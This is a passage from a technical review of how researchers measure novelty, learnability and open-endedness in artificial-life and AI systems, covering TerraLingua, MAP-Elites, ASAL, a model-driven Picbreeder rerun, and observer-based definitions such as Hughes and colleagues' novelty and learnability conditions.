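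According to Taylor, an open-ended system must keep exploring the possibilities it already has and sometimes discover a "door-opening" state that makes new ones available. Hintze's agents explore because a path becomes less rewarding when others adopt it. But each gene stands for one fixed move, and the world has no physics through which a combination of moves could have a new effect. Karl Sims's creatures lived in a simulated physical world, so a change in body shape could lead to a new way of moving, such as falling over.

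Taylor reached this conclusion by examining how the model works, without measuring its output. This method is convincing for a world with three moves, where one can see that nothing opens up new possibilities. It would be much harder to apply to Geb, whose rules allow new signals and responses that even its designer cannot interpret.

### Tracing what artifacts descend from

*TerraLingua* adds ancestry to the measures of novelty and complexity. Its language-model agents need food and live for at most 100 steps. They can write, edit or destroy short texts, which they leave to later agents. Each run began with 20 agents and ended after 3,000 steps or when all the agents had died. The researchers tested eight conditions with five runs each.

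The AI Anthropologist, the language model that analyzes the logs, scored each text's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier texts in the run. It also identified which earlier texts influenced each new one, counting only reuse, modification or a direct reference to an idea. *Lineage depth* is the length of a text's longest chain of ancestors. In one lineage, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. Researchers have also used tree balance, a measure of how evenly a family tree branches, to study lineages of images.

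A separate formula measured complexity by combining vocabulary, sentence structure, how hard the text was to compress and how hard it was for a language model to predict. The table gives averages for five of the conditions, and "highly novel" means a score above 4.2.

| Condition | Steps survived | Highly novel texts | Complexity | Deepest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core: scarce food, free writing | 1,671 | 0.21% | 0.68 | 175 |
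| Creative: instructions urge creativity | 108 | 0.19% | 0.73 | – |
| Abundance: plentiful food, longer memory | 419 | 1.06% | 0.63 | 102 |
| Artifact cost: each text costs energy | – | 0.98% | 0.60 | – |
| Inert: agents cannot see existing texts | 2,251 | 0.12% | 0.60 | – |

The abundance condition had five times the core condition's share of highly novel texts, but its texts were simpler and their lineages shallower. *TerraLingua* attributes this to noisy production, in which agents wrote new things but seldom developed them. It compares this to television static, where every frame is new but none develops into anything. Its criterion for open-endedness therefore requires persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity as well as novelty. The core condition came closest to meeting it.

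The inert condition is a useful check on the ancestry method. Agents in that condition could not read one another's texts, so deep lineages would have meant that the AI Anthropologist was inventing connections, but the lineages it found were shallow.

The comparison between core and abundance is weaker. The core populations survived four times as long, which gave their lineages more time to grow. Dividing the average depth by the average survival time gives about 10 links per 100 steps in the core condition and 24 in the abundance condition, which reverses the ranking. Short runs also have an advantage on novelty, because there are few earlier texts to compare theirs with. A note from the first step that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored the maximum of 5. Comparing both conditions over the same number of steps would show whether abundant food discouraged agents from building on earlier work.

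The complexity scores have a similar problem. The creative condition had the highest average, although its agents neglected to eat or reproduce and died out after about 108 steps. Instructions to be creative may have led the model to write more elaborate prose from the start. *TerraLingua*'s own criterion requires complexity to rise, which an average over the whole run cannot show.

A deep lineage can also consist of trivial revisions. Most texts in every condition scored zero for novelty, and in the core condition only about 1 in 250 scored above 3. A chain of 175 texts could therefore be a long series of improvements or the same notice repeated with small changes. Telling them apart requires measuring how much each text differs from the ones before it.

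## Measuring novelty as distance between outputs

To measure how much two artifacts differ, an evaluator first has to describe both in numbers. Novelty search uses the coordinates of the spot where a robot stops. Such descriptions place artifacts in a *feature space*, where similar ones lie close together. People can define the features by hand or use a neural network to produce them. Either way, a program can then calculate how new a picture, text or simulation is without information about its purpose, but the result reflects only the differences that the features record.

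### Scoring a grid of designs

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, divided a hand-written feature space into cells and searched for the best artifact in each one. The user of their algorithm, MAP-Elites, chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The program starts with some random designs and then repeats three steps:

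1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of the design in it.
2. Measure the copy's performance and its features, which determine its cell.
3. Keep the copy if its cell is empty or if it outperforms the design already there, which the program then discards.

A tall, heavy robot therefore never competes with a short, light one. Researchers call this kind of search *quality diversity*, because it looks for many kinds of artifact and a good example of each. The numbers in this small grid are the speeds of the fastest robots found so far.

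| Height | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 4 | – |
| Medium | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Tall | – | 2 | – |

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines the two standard scores, coverage and the QD-score. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain a design, here 6 of 9, or 67 percent. The *QD-score* is the sum of the performances in all cells, here 29. A short, heavy robot with a speed of 1 would raise coverage to 78 percent and the QD-score to 30. A robot of medium height and weight with a speed of 8 would change neither score, because its cell already holds a faster robot. This would be true even if the new robot moved in a way that no earlier robot had.

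Very different grids can have the same QD-score. Three robots with speeds of 10, 10 and 9 also score 29 but cover only a third of the cells. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore plots how much coverage remains as the minimum acceptable performance rises. With a minimum speed of 8, coverage falls to 11 percent in the first grid but stays at 33 percent in the second.

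Coverage alone can reward aimless variation. In a preliminary experiment, Mouret and Clune searched for small neural networks that recognize patterns, and arranged them by connection cost and modularity. MAP-Elites had the highest coverage, but random sampling came second, ahead of a conventional evolutionary algorithm and a variant of novelty search.

A MAP-Elites run can also fill every cell of its grid and still score poorly. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, ran the algorithm 20 times on a maze, using a grid of 1,024 cells with a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many of their robots just drove around inside a dead end.

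For an open-ended system, the larger problem is that a grid has a fixed number of cells. Once each cell holds the best possible design, neither score can rise, whatever the system produces next. A low score is also hard to interpret because some cells may be impossible to fill. For instance, physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight.

### How the axes decide what is new

Researchers have nearly always picked the features by hand for each task, and *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) calls this choice crucial because it determines which solutions count as novel. Pugh and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by describing the same maze robots in two ways. The first description was the place where a robot stopped. The second was the direction it mostly faced (north, east, south or west) in each of five equal periods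 of its trip, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible descriptions.

Suppose two robots reach the same spot, one by driving north and then east, the other by driving east and then north. The distance between their behaviors is zero if we compare where they stopped, but not if we compare the directions they faced along the way. Comparing directions also gives a distance of zero between two robots that keep facing north, even if one drives down a long corridor and the other is stuck against a wall.

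The stopping point was much more useful than direction for solving the mazes. In the hardest maze, only one of the methods guided by direction alone found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. The direction-only methods did worse than selecting the robots closest to the goal, while every method that used stopping points did better. A robot can face every combination of directions without getting near the exit, but one that keeps finding new places to stop will eventually reach it.

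Pugh and colleagues then assumed that a user wanted robots with many different patterns of direction, and scored every method on a grid of those patterns. In the hardest maze, methods guided by stopping points scored higher on this grid than methods guided by direction. A method that used both stopping points and direction was among the best in all three mazes. The features that suit a final score may therefore be the wrong ones for guiding the search.

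### Comparing the frames of a simulation

Writing the axes by hand requires knowing beforehand which differences between outputs matter, and nobody knows this for an open-ended system. A neural network can supply the axes instead by turning each output into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar outputs.

The designers still have to decide what to embed. *Loreley* (2026) evolves whole collections of program files and places each version on a grid according to the average embedding of its files. A patch to a few files hardly changes that average, and 167 representative versions fell into only 13 cells. *Loreley* cautions that the number of cells filled does not alone show whether the grid separates programs by their value for future changes.

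For images, many researchers use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned pictures from the internet. It gives a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings, so its features reflect what people say about pictures as well as how the pictures look. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used it as a stand-in for a human observer. Their method, ASAL, runs a simulation, saves some of its frames as images and compares each frame with the most similar earlier one:

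score = average over frames T of [max over earlier frames T′ of ⟨v(T), v(T′)⟩]

Here v(T) is the embedding of frame T, and the brackets ⟨ ⟩ stand for the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A lower score means more novelty.

For example, suppose the second frame of a simulation has a similarity of 0.90 to the first, and the third has a similarity of 0.95 to the first and 0.80 to the second. The second and third frames' similarities to their nearest earlier frames are 0.90 and 0.95, so the score is the average, 0.925. The third frame counts as less novel than the second because it mostly returns to the first, even though it differs a good deal from the one just before it. If its similarity to the first frame were only 0.70, its nearest earlier frame would be the second, at 0.80, and the score would improve to 0.85.

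ASAL's main test used grids of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. There are 18 combinations of state and neighbor count, and a rule sets the next state to alive or dead for each one, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. The best-known rule is Conway's Game of Life, which produces gliders and other lasting patterns from random starts. Kumar and colleagues ran every rule from 256 random starts, for 2,048 steps each, and compared 32 frames per run.

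The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 percent, and the highest-ranked rules produced changing patterns that neither died down nor exploded. This is encouraging, since the ranking used no information about which rules people find interesting. But the top 5 percent of 262,144 rules is about 13,000 rules, so thousands of less rich rules may have ranked above the Game of Life. A run of 32 frames also cannot show whether the novelty would last.

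Kumar and colleagues left out three other kinds of simulation. Two of them, Boids, which simulates flocks, and Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, seemed unable to sustain novelty in early trials. The researchers suspected that the third kind, automata controlled by neural networks, was so flexible that it might keep changing without forming any meaningful structure. ASAL's score therefore works best where the simulation itself rules out most kinds of meaningless change.

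### Later tests of the ASAL score

Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, classified the same 262,144 rules by whether they let patterns multiply, and found that 20,152 did. This property had a correlation of −0.002 with the ASAL score, and Yin concludes that visual novelty and self-replication are independent. This makes sense because a pattern that fills the grid with copies of itself can look repetitive even though it is reproducing, as all life does.

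The classification was rough, though. When Yin took 2,500 of the rules classified as having no multiplying patterns and ran them for twice as long, 66 percent met the same criterion. Only an estimated 1.56 percent of all rules pass a stricter test, in which deleting a single cell from the pattern usually stops it from copying itself. Errors in the labels would hide a weak relationship, so the result mainly rules out a strong one.

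Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, reversed the score by subtracting the highest similarity from 1, so that higher means more novel. They used it to assess ASAL++, in which a second model watches a video of a Lenia simulation and writes a new target for it, such as a kind of creature. The program then adjusts the simulation to match, and the cycle repeats. One version matched only the newest target, while the other matched the whole list of targets so far.

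Over nine starting prompts, the first version had an average novelty score of 0.052 and the second 0.049. Between the first and last rounds, the score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 in the first version and by 0.002 ± 0.004 in the second, which is no clear change. The first version was more novel but less coherent. In one run, a purple glider had vanished by the second round, and later rounds did not resemble earlier ones. The second version could develop an idea, for example from a microbe to clusters of microbes to clusters that moved, but it sometimes got stuck. In a run that began with a flower, the second model proposed "fragment" four times in a row.

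The score barely reflects this contrast because it compares frames within one simulation, while the two versions differ most in how each simulation relates to the previous one. Comparing frames across rounds would have favored the erratic version even more. Neither calculation would show that one version was developing an idea, because that requires tracing what each artifact inherited from earlier ones.

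Other researchers have changed what the distance measures or how a system uses it. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) calculates its measure from how a simulation's states lead to one another, and uses CLIP distances between images as a separate check. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) describes an art-making program that compares each new work with the most similar earlier one, using both text and image embeddings. When novelty declines, the program may combine more varied concepts or try another style. It does not simply maximize the novelty score, which reduces the pressure to produce images whose only merit is a strange embedding.

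### Picbreeder with models in place of people

Earle and colleagues applied such measures to their rerun of Picbreeder with vision-language models, and compared the results with the site's 9,758 human-bred images. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, with ten agents working in parallel. They repeated each condition six times with different random seeds. The agents normally used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse and often got stuck on mushroom shapes.

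They scored each archive in four ways. *Semantic recall* is the comparison with 1,824 object names, made with a model that embeds text and images in the same space:

recall = (1/1,824) × Σ over names of [highest similarity between the name and any image]

The paper's main text instead describes a sum of the smallest distances, but the published scores cannot have been calculated this way. The paper treats higher scores as better, but a larger sum of distances would be worse. A sum over 1,824 names would also be far larger than the reported 0.08 to 0.09. An appendix describes finding the highest similarity between each name and any image, and averaging those similarities is consistent with both the direction and the size of the scores.

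*Visual coverage* uses representative images instead of a grid. The program picks a random image, then repeatedly adds the image farthest from all those already picked, until it has 100 representatives. The score is the smallest radius at which equal-sized spheres around the representatives contain every image. With images at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and only two representatives, the program might start at 0 and add 10. The image at 2 would then be the farthest from its nearest representative, so the score would be 2. Adding fifty more images between 0 and 2 would not change the score.

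*Semantic coverage* is the same radius calculated from captions. A vision-language model describes each image in one sentence, and a text model turns the sentences into embeddings. *Tree balance* is the evenness of the images' family tree.

In the table, "default" agents could see one previous step of their session. In the "1,000 personalities" runs, each session also began with one of 1,000 invented traits, such as a love of fractals. In the random runs, a program made every choice by chance. The ± figures are standard errors.

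| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Default agents | 0.087 ± 0.001 | 0.614 ± 0.002 | 0.696 ± 0.004 | 0.235 ± 0.026 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 ± 0.001 | 0.665 ± 0.004 | 0.734 ± 0.013 | 0.476 ± 0.013 |
| Random choices | 0.080 ± 0.001 | 0.612 ± 0.005 | 0.692 ± 0.002 | 0.540 ± 0.003 |

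The default agents made more recognizable images than chance did, but their archives were hardly more varied. They published many versions of the same few fox and fishbone shapes. People took bigger steps between publications and ended up with sharper images. Visual coverage reflects this difference best, and humans scored clearly higher on it than every other condition.

Semantic recall shows a much smaller gap between the default agents and humans. The agents made up 0.007 of the 0.009 points between random choices and humans, although Earle and colleagues say that the human archive is plainly more evocative and diverse. The agents also had help that Picbreeder's visitors lacked, because they were told to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects, which is close to what recall measures.

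The researchers also varied the agents' memory and added random choices. Agents that saw no previous steps published so many duplicates that visual coverage fell to 0.527. When agents saw ten previous steps, visual coverage was even lower, at 0.512, and several archives filled with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Making a quarter of the choices at random raised visual coverage to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717 without reducing recall, but the images were less refined.

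A small number of personalities did not help. With ten, the agents divided the archive into private territories, and one looking for the red of terracotta clay published many almost identical red squares.

### Noise that counts as variety

On semantic coverage, the runs with 1,000 personalities scored 0.004 higher than humans, a difference well within the standard error. But 10 to 20 percent of the images in the archives from these runs were dense, mostly gray patterns that nobody could interpret. Such patterns were almost absent from the other conditions.

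Earle and colleagues compare these images to adversarial attacks, inputs that make a neural network detect something that is not there. Many of the traits were abstract, and an agent searching for a picture of guilt, for example, may find it in a meaningless pattern because it is playing a role. Another trait was a fondness for bad television reception, which favors noisy images. If the captioning model then describes one pattern as rippling water and another as tangled wire, the distance between the captions is large, and the archive appears to contain many different subjects.

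The way the radius is calculated makes this worse. A few odd images would do little harm, since each could take one of the 100 spheres and the other images would still determine the radius. But 10 to 20 percent of 2,000 images is 200 to 400, more than enough to use up all the spheres. Recalculating the radius without the odd images would show how much of the 0.734 they account for.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions. This is a more likely problem than Goodhart's law, which usually applies when a system optimizes for its own score, because these agents never saw theirs. If the model mistakes a meaningless pattern for a subject when choosing images, it may well make the same mistake when captioning them. Hiding the evaluation results from the system is therefore not enough if the system and the evaluator rely on the same model.

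Pugh and colleagues mention work from 2015 that had already used MAP-Elites to collect such images, which fool image-recognition networks. Distance in embedding space can mislead even when the network makes no recognition error. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) counts an image as novel if a statistical model trained on other competitions assigns a low probability to its CLIP embedding, and stresses that such an image need not have any aesthetic or semantic value.

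Tree balance failed for a simpler reason. Choosing parents at random scored highest, at 0.540, because it favors no image over another. The default agents scored low because they kept branching from the same few images, but a higher score is not always better. A score closer to the human figure of 0.363 is not always better either, since the runs with ten personalities scored 0.373 and produced the archives with the red squares.

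### Proposed repairs

Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each uninterpretable image several times to find out what it is. If the captions agree, the pattern probably suits one agent's taste, whereas widely varying captions may mean that several agents shaped it to satisfy different tastes at once. An evaluator could also give less weight to images whose captions keep changing, but that would penalize good abstract pictures and miss any pattern that the model captions wrongly in the same way every time.

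Another option is to check whether each image resembles a recognizable object. Earle and colleagues' *semantic fidelity* score finds the object name that best matches each image and averages those similarities over the archive. It counts every image, including those that match nothing, which recall ignores because it starts from the names. Adding personalities lowered fidelity.

Fidelity alone is easy to cheat. An archive of 2,000 copies of one excellent skull image would score very well, though its covering radius would be zero. Requiring both high fidelity and a large radius would exclude the copies and most of the noise. But it would also penalize good images of things not on the list of names, and an open-ended system should produce such images.

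Earle and colleagues also propose studies in which people judge the archives or breed images under controlled conditions. Researchers could correct or drop any formula whose ranking of the archives differed from people's, and use the remaining formulas to score archives too large for anyone to look through, as long as the new images were not too different from the ones people had judged.

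## Measuring novelty and learnability through an observer's predictions

The distance between two artifacts shows that they differ, but not whether the difference follows a pattern. An observer can look for a pattern by watching a system for a while and trying to predict its later output. If new artifacts keep getting harder to predict, the system is still producing something new. If experience improves the predictions, the new artifacts have structure that the observer can learn. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by these two conditions.

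### The two conditions

A system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E stands for the average loss over the system's randomness. One could estimate this average by running many copies of the system.

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
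- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, however much the observer has seen, the system will always go on to produce an artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always improves the observer's prediction of a given later artifact. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions.

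In a table of losses, novelty requires each row to keep reaching new highs, and learnability requires each column to fall from top to bottom. This invented system passes as far as the table goes:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on no. 2 | Loss on no. 3 | Loss on no. 4 | Loss on no. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | – | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | – | – | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 5 |

In the first row, artifact 4 is easier to predict than artifact 3. The novelty condition allows this because artifact 5 is harder to predict than both. The system would be open-ended only if it continued in the same way forever.

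A television showing random noise fails. Suppose the brightness of one point on the screen varies around an unknown average with a variance of 1, and the observer predicts the average of the values so far. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/t:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on no. 2 | Loss on no. 3 | Loss on no. 4 | Loss on no. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | – | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
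| 3 | – | – | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1.25 |

The columns fall because the observer gradually learns how the noise behaves. Hughes and colleagues explain that the television is no longer novel once the observer has learned this. Under their formula, however, the noise never meets the novelty condition, because every row is flat from the start. They argue similarly that a language model trained once on a fixed set of texts cannot keep surprising an observer that can model those texts. They add that new training data or new material in the prompt could change this.

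Now suppose that somebody with a remote control switches to an unrelated channel before every artifact, and that each channel is more erratic than the last:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on no. 2 | Loss on no. 3 | Loss on no. 4 | Loss on no. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | – | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | – | – | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 9 |

The values rise along each row but stay flat within each column because earlier channels give no information about the next one, so this television is novel but not learnable.

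The definition has no separate term for interestingness. The observer's choice of loss determines which features matter, much as a research student reads a paper for its method and ignores its font. The observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent some that are novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended.

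Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on what the observer knows and can learn, although it can be measured once the observer and loss are fixed. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. The designs may be new to a mouse, but it cannot learn the principles behind them. An aerospace engineering student can learn those principles, while an alien with vast knowledge of the subject may find nothing new.

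A single artifact that made a later prediction worse would violate the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history fails to reduce the loss with only a small probability, δ. Under both versions, a system either meets the condition or doesn't, but *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which adopts the definition, places many current AI systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

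### Compression and time horizons

Hughes and colleagues also offer a version based on compression, which they conjecture is equivalent under suitable conditions. The observer uses the first t artifacts to build a code for describing later ones, and the length of the description in bits replaces the loss. The code may leave out details as long as the error stays below a set limit. A listener who knows ten folk tunes might need 400 bits to write down the fiftieth, but only 250 after hearing forty, because many of its phrases are familiar. The system is learnable if a longer history always shortens the description. It is novel if, for any fixed history, tunes that need longer descriptions keep coming.

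Nobody can watch a system forever, so they also define a system as *finitely open-ended* if it meets the novelty and learnability conditions up to a time horizon τ. This definition needs a slightly adjusted novelty condition, because the last artifact before the horizon has no later one to compare it with. They estimate that the game-playing agent AdA was open-ended for about a month of training.

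The observer's memory can also limit the horizon over which a system counts as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity. At first, each article helps the reader understand later ones. Eventually the reader begins to forget. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will find an article on the chain rule harder than before. Learnability then fails, even though Wikipedia has not changed and unread articles remain.

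### Earlier definitions

The idea of judging a surprise by what an observer can learn from it is decades old. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) traces it to two kinds of learning program he designed in 1990 and 1991. The first kind earned a reward for prediction errors, which encouraged it to explore but could keep it watching a source of noise. The second kind earned a reward for improving its predictions.

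In Schmidhuber's theory, data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while the description is getting shorter:

interestingness ∝ ∂(beauty) / ∂(time)

This rate of improvement is called *learning progress*. If an observer needs 900 bits to record a piece in an unfamiliar musical style, and 600 after some practice, the progress is 300 bits. An observer in a dark room needs only a few bits from the start and cannot improve. Recording white noise might take 1,000 bits both before and after practice. Both are boring, the dark room because it is already predictable and the noise because practice doesn't make it more predictable. Hughes and colleagues also require that harder artifacts keep arriving, so a system is not open-ended if its observer learns one difficult lesson and then nothing more.

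In practice, noise can produce apparent learning progress. Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, used a neural network that reconstructs images as the observer. Ren measured the network's error on first seeing an image, L₀, and again after a few training steps on that image, L_T. The improvement, L₀ − L_T, was too generous to very noisy images because their initial errors were so large. If noise goes from 0.50 to 0.35 and an unfamiliar letter from 0.12 to 0.02, for example, the noise improves more. Ren therefore multiplied the improvement by two further factors:

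R = (L₀ − L_T) × exp(−(L₀ − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−L_T / τ)

The first factor favors images whose initial error is near a chosen level, μ, and the second favors a low final error. The settings σ and τ control how strict these factors are. With a network trained on handwritten digits, the combined score ranked Korean and Greek characters above noise-blended digits with the same initial error, and scored pure noise near zero. Dividing the improvement by the initial error worked badly because familiar digits scored higher than unfamiliar characters.

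Ren's score separates structure from noise, but someone has to choose how unfamiliar a good image should be. The network also returns to its original state before each image, so the score can rate individual images but cannot show whether the network would keep learning from a long sequence of them.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, a year before Hughes and colleagues. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at every point in time, it will later produce something the observer counts as new, so the process must produce infinitely many distinct things.

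The definition leaves the meaning of "new" to the observer, and Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that a naive observer will accept trivial cases as open-ended. Examples are an agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and an agent that aims for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum without reaching it. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the counting agent is not open-ended to any observer who works out the rule, because that observer can predict the next goal perfectly. Sigaud and colleagues instead suggest using more demanding observers, or requiring new kinds of goals as well as new goals. They concede that even new kinds of goals can be trivial.

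They also point out that confirming open-endedness would mean waiting forever. They propose instead plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating. If the curve levels off, the agent is not open-ended, but even logarithmic growth would count as open-ended. An agent that finds one new goal each time the number of steps doubles would have about 10 goals after 1,000 steps and 20 after a million. Over any run of practical length, such a curve is hard to distinguish from one that is about to level off.

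### A random walk meets both conditions

Hughes and colleagues say that their definition can rule out systems that keep changing but are otherwise uninteresting, such as white noise. A simple calculation, not from their paper, shows that it does not rule out all of them. Suppose a program starts at zero and repeatedly tosses a coin, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The running total after each toss is an artifact.

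Heads and tails cancel out on average, so the best forecast of any later total is the current one. The forecast will be wrong by the sum of the T − t tosses still to come. The variances of independent tosses add up, so if each toss has variance σ², the expected squared error is:

E[ℓ(t, T)] = (T − t) × σ²

Here σ² is 1, which gives these losses:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on no. 2 | Loss on no. 3 | Loss on no. 4 | Loss on no. 5 |
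|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 |

The values rise along every row and fall down every column, however far the table extends. The program therefore counts as open-ended, although nobody would find it interesting. The compression version gives the same result on average. Describing the total one, two, three and four tosses ahead takes at least 1, 1.5, 1.81 and 2.03 bits, respectively.

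The program passes the learnability condition even though the observer learns nothing about how it works. The forecasting rule is the same after a million tosses as after one. A longer history helps only because it gives the observer a more recent total to start from, and this satisfies the condition just as a better understanding of the system would.

The losses grow without limit because the total can keep drifting farther away, much as robots in the maze without outer walls could always stop somewhere new. But the novelty condition requires only that the losses keep rising, however slightly. If the program halved its total before each toss, the losses one, two, three and four tosses ahead would be 1, 1.25, 1.31 and 1.33. They would meet the condition because they would keep rising, by smaller and smaller amounts, even though they would never exceed 4/3.

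The verdict also depends on what counts as an artifact. If the artifacts are the individual tosses instead of the totals, the rows are flat and the program fails, like the noisy television. Yet anyone can work out the tosses from the totals and vice versa, so two descriptions containing the same information lead to opposite verdicts.

Hughes and colleagues could reply that the loss reflects what the observer finds interesting, so an observer who cares about more than a running total would choose a different one. But they also require the observer to choose the loss without knowing the system, and squared error is an ordinary choice for a series of numbers.

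### Subtracting the noise

One repair is to subtract the part of the loss caused by unavoidable randomness. Hughes and colleagues suggest this when the averages are only estimates, but the random walk requires the correction even when they are exact. Its entire loss comes from future tosses, so the corrected loss is zero throughout the table and the program fails both conditions.

For a method, they refer to work on curious agents, programs that explore by seeking out what they cannot yet predict. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the agent's neural network two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate of how much that observation varies at random. The agent's reward is:

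reward = average over all parts of the observation of [(actual − predicted)² − η × estimated variance]

The setting η controls how much of the estimated noise to subtract. One test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs, while the corrected network learned to reward both kinds equally. In a simulated set of rooms containing a noisy television that responded to the agent's actions, only the agent with the correction explored much of the space. Without the television, the two curious agents explored about equally well.

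The correction has several drawbacks. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, and it adds two settings to tune, η and a limit on how much variance the network can predict. It also predicts only one step ahead, whereas Hughes and colleagues' conditions compare predictions over every distance. In the random walk, subtracting the variance of a single toss leaves a loss of T − t − 1, which still rises along the rows and falls down the columns, so the observer would need a separate noise estimate for every distance.

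The estimate can also be wrong. A network that has not yet learned the structure of a complicated artifact may treat it as random, and the correction would then cancel a loss that further learning could have reduced. Mavor-Parker and colleagues would prefer to measure reducible uncertainty directly, but describe this as an unsolved problem for high-dimensional data.

Biological evolution depends on random mutations, so even an observer who understood it completely could not predict which species will appear. Subtracting everything that observer could not predict, even if it were estimated perfectly, would remove much of what makes evolution's products new.

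The amount of unavoidable randomness in data also depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose starting value completely determines its output. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, for an observer who lacks that value and has realistic limits on computing time, a secure generator's output contains almost as much randomness as true noise and almost no structure.

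They define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that such an observer can extract from data. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they choose the program P with the smallest total description length:

length of P + average number of bits needed to describe the data using P

The first term is epiplexity, and the second is the part that remains random to the observer. For the coin-tossing program, the second term grows with the number of tosses, but the first is only a few lines of code long. Epiplexity therefore handles the random walk better than squared error does. A test for open-endedness could check whether a system's epiplexity keeps growing as its archive grows.

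Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how much the loss exceeds its final value at each step of training. If the loss goes 5, 3, 2, 2, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4. If it stays at 8 throughout, as it would for pure noise, the estimate is zero. They call the reasoning behind this method heuristic, but their more rigorous method is harder to carry out. Both require trying different network sizes and amounts of training data to find the best combination for a given computing budget. Applying either method to a growing archive would mean repeating this work many times.

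### Information that improves performance

Neither epiplexity nor the observer's loss indicates whether a system is getting better at anything. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* objects that, under the definitions of both Sigaud and Hughes, an agent can keep producing novel, learnable strategies without gaining any information that improves its results. Sigaud and colleagues had already named this as the main limitation of their work.

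The paper's alternative applies to *bandits*, simple problems named after slot machines. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts about the environment, written θ. The *bit-equivalent* of an average reward ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose actions that earn it:

B(ρ) = smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with average reward of at least ρ

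I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how much the choice of action depends on the facts. Suppose one of eight slot machines always pays 1, the others pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Picking at random earns 1/8 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires knowing which machine pays, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

By this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards that require more and more information. More precisely, the average bit-equivalent of its rewards up to time T must grow at least in proportion to T.

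No environment with a finite number of actions can meet this requirement. Specifying one of N actions takes at most log N units of information, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed log N, even if the agent learns far more. If the eight machines paid fixed amounts with endless decimals, a single payment would reveal unlimited information, but 3 bits would still be enough to name the best machine.

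Having infinitely many machines does not help if their average payments are drawn independently from the same distribution. After T steps, the agent has tried at most T machines, so naming the best one it has found takes no more than log T, which grows too slowly to qualify.

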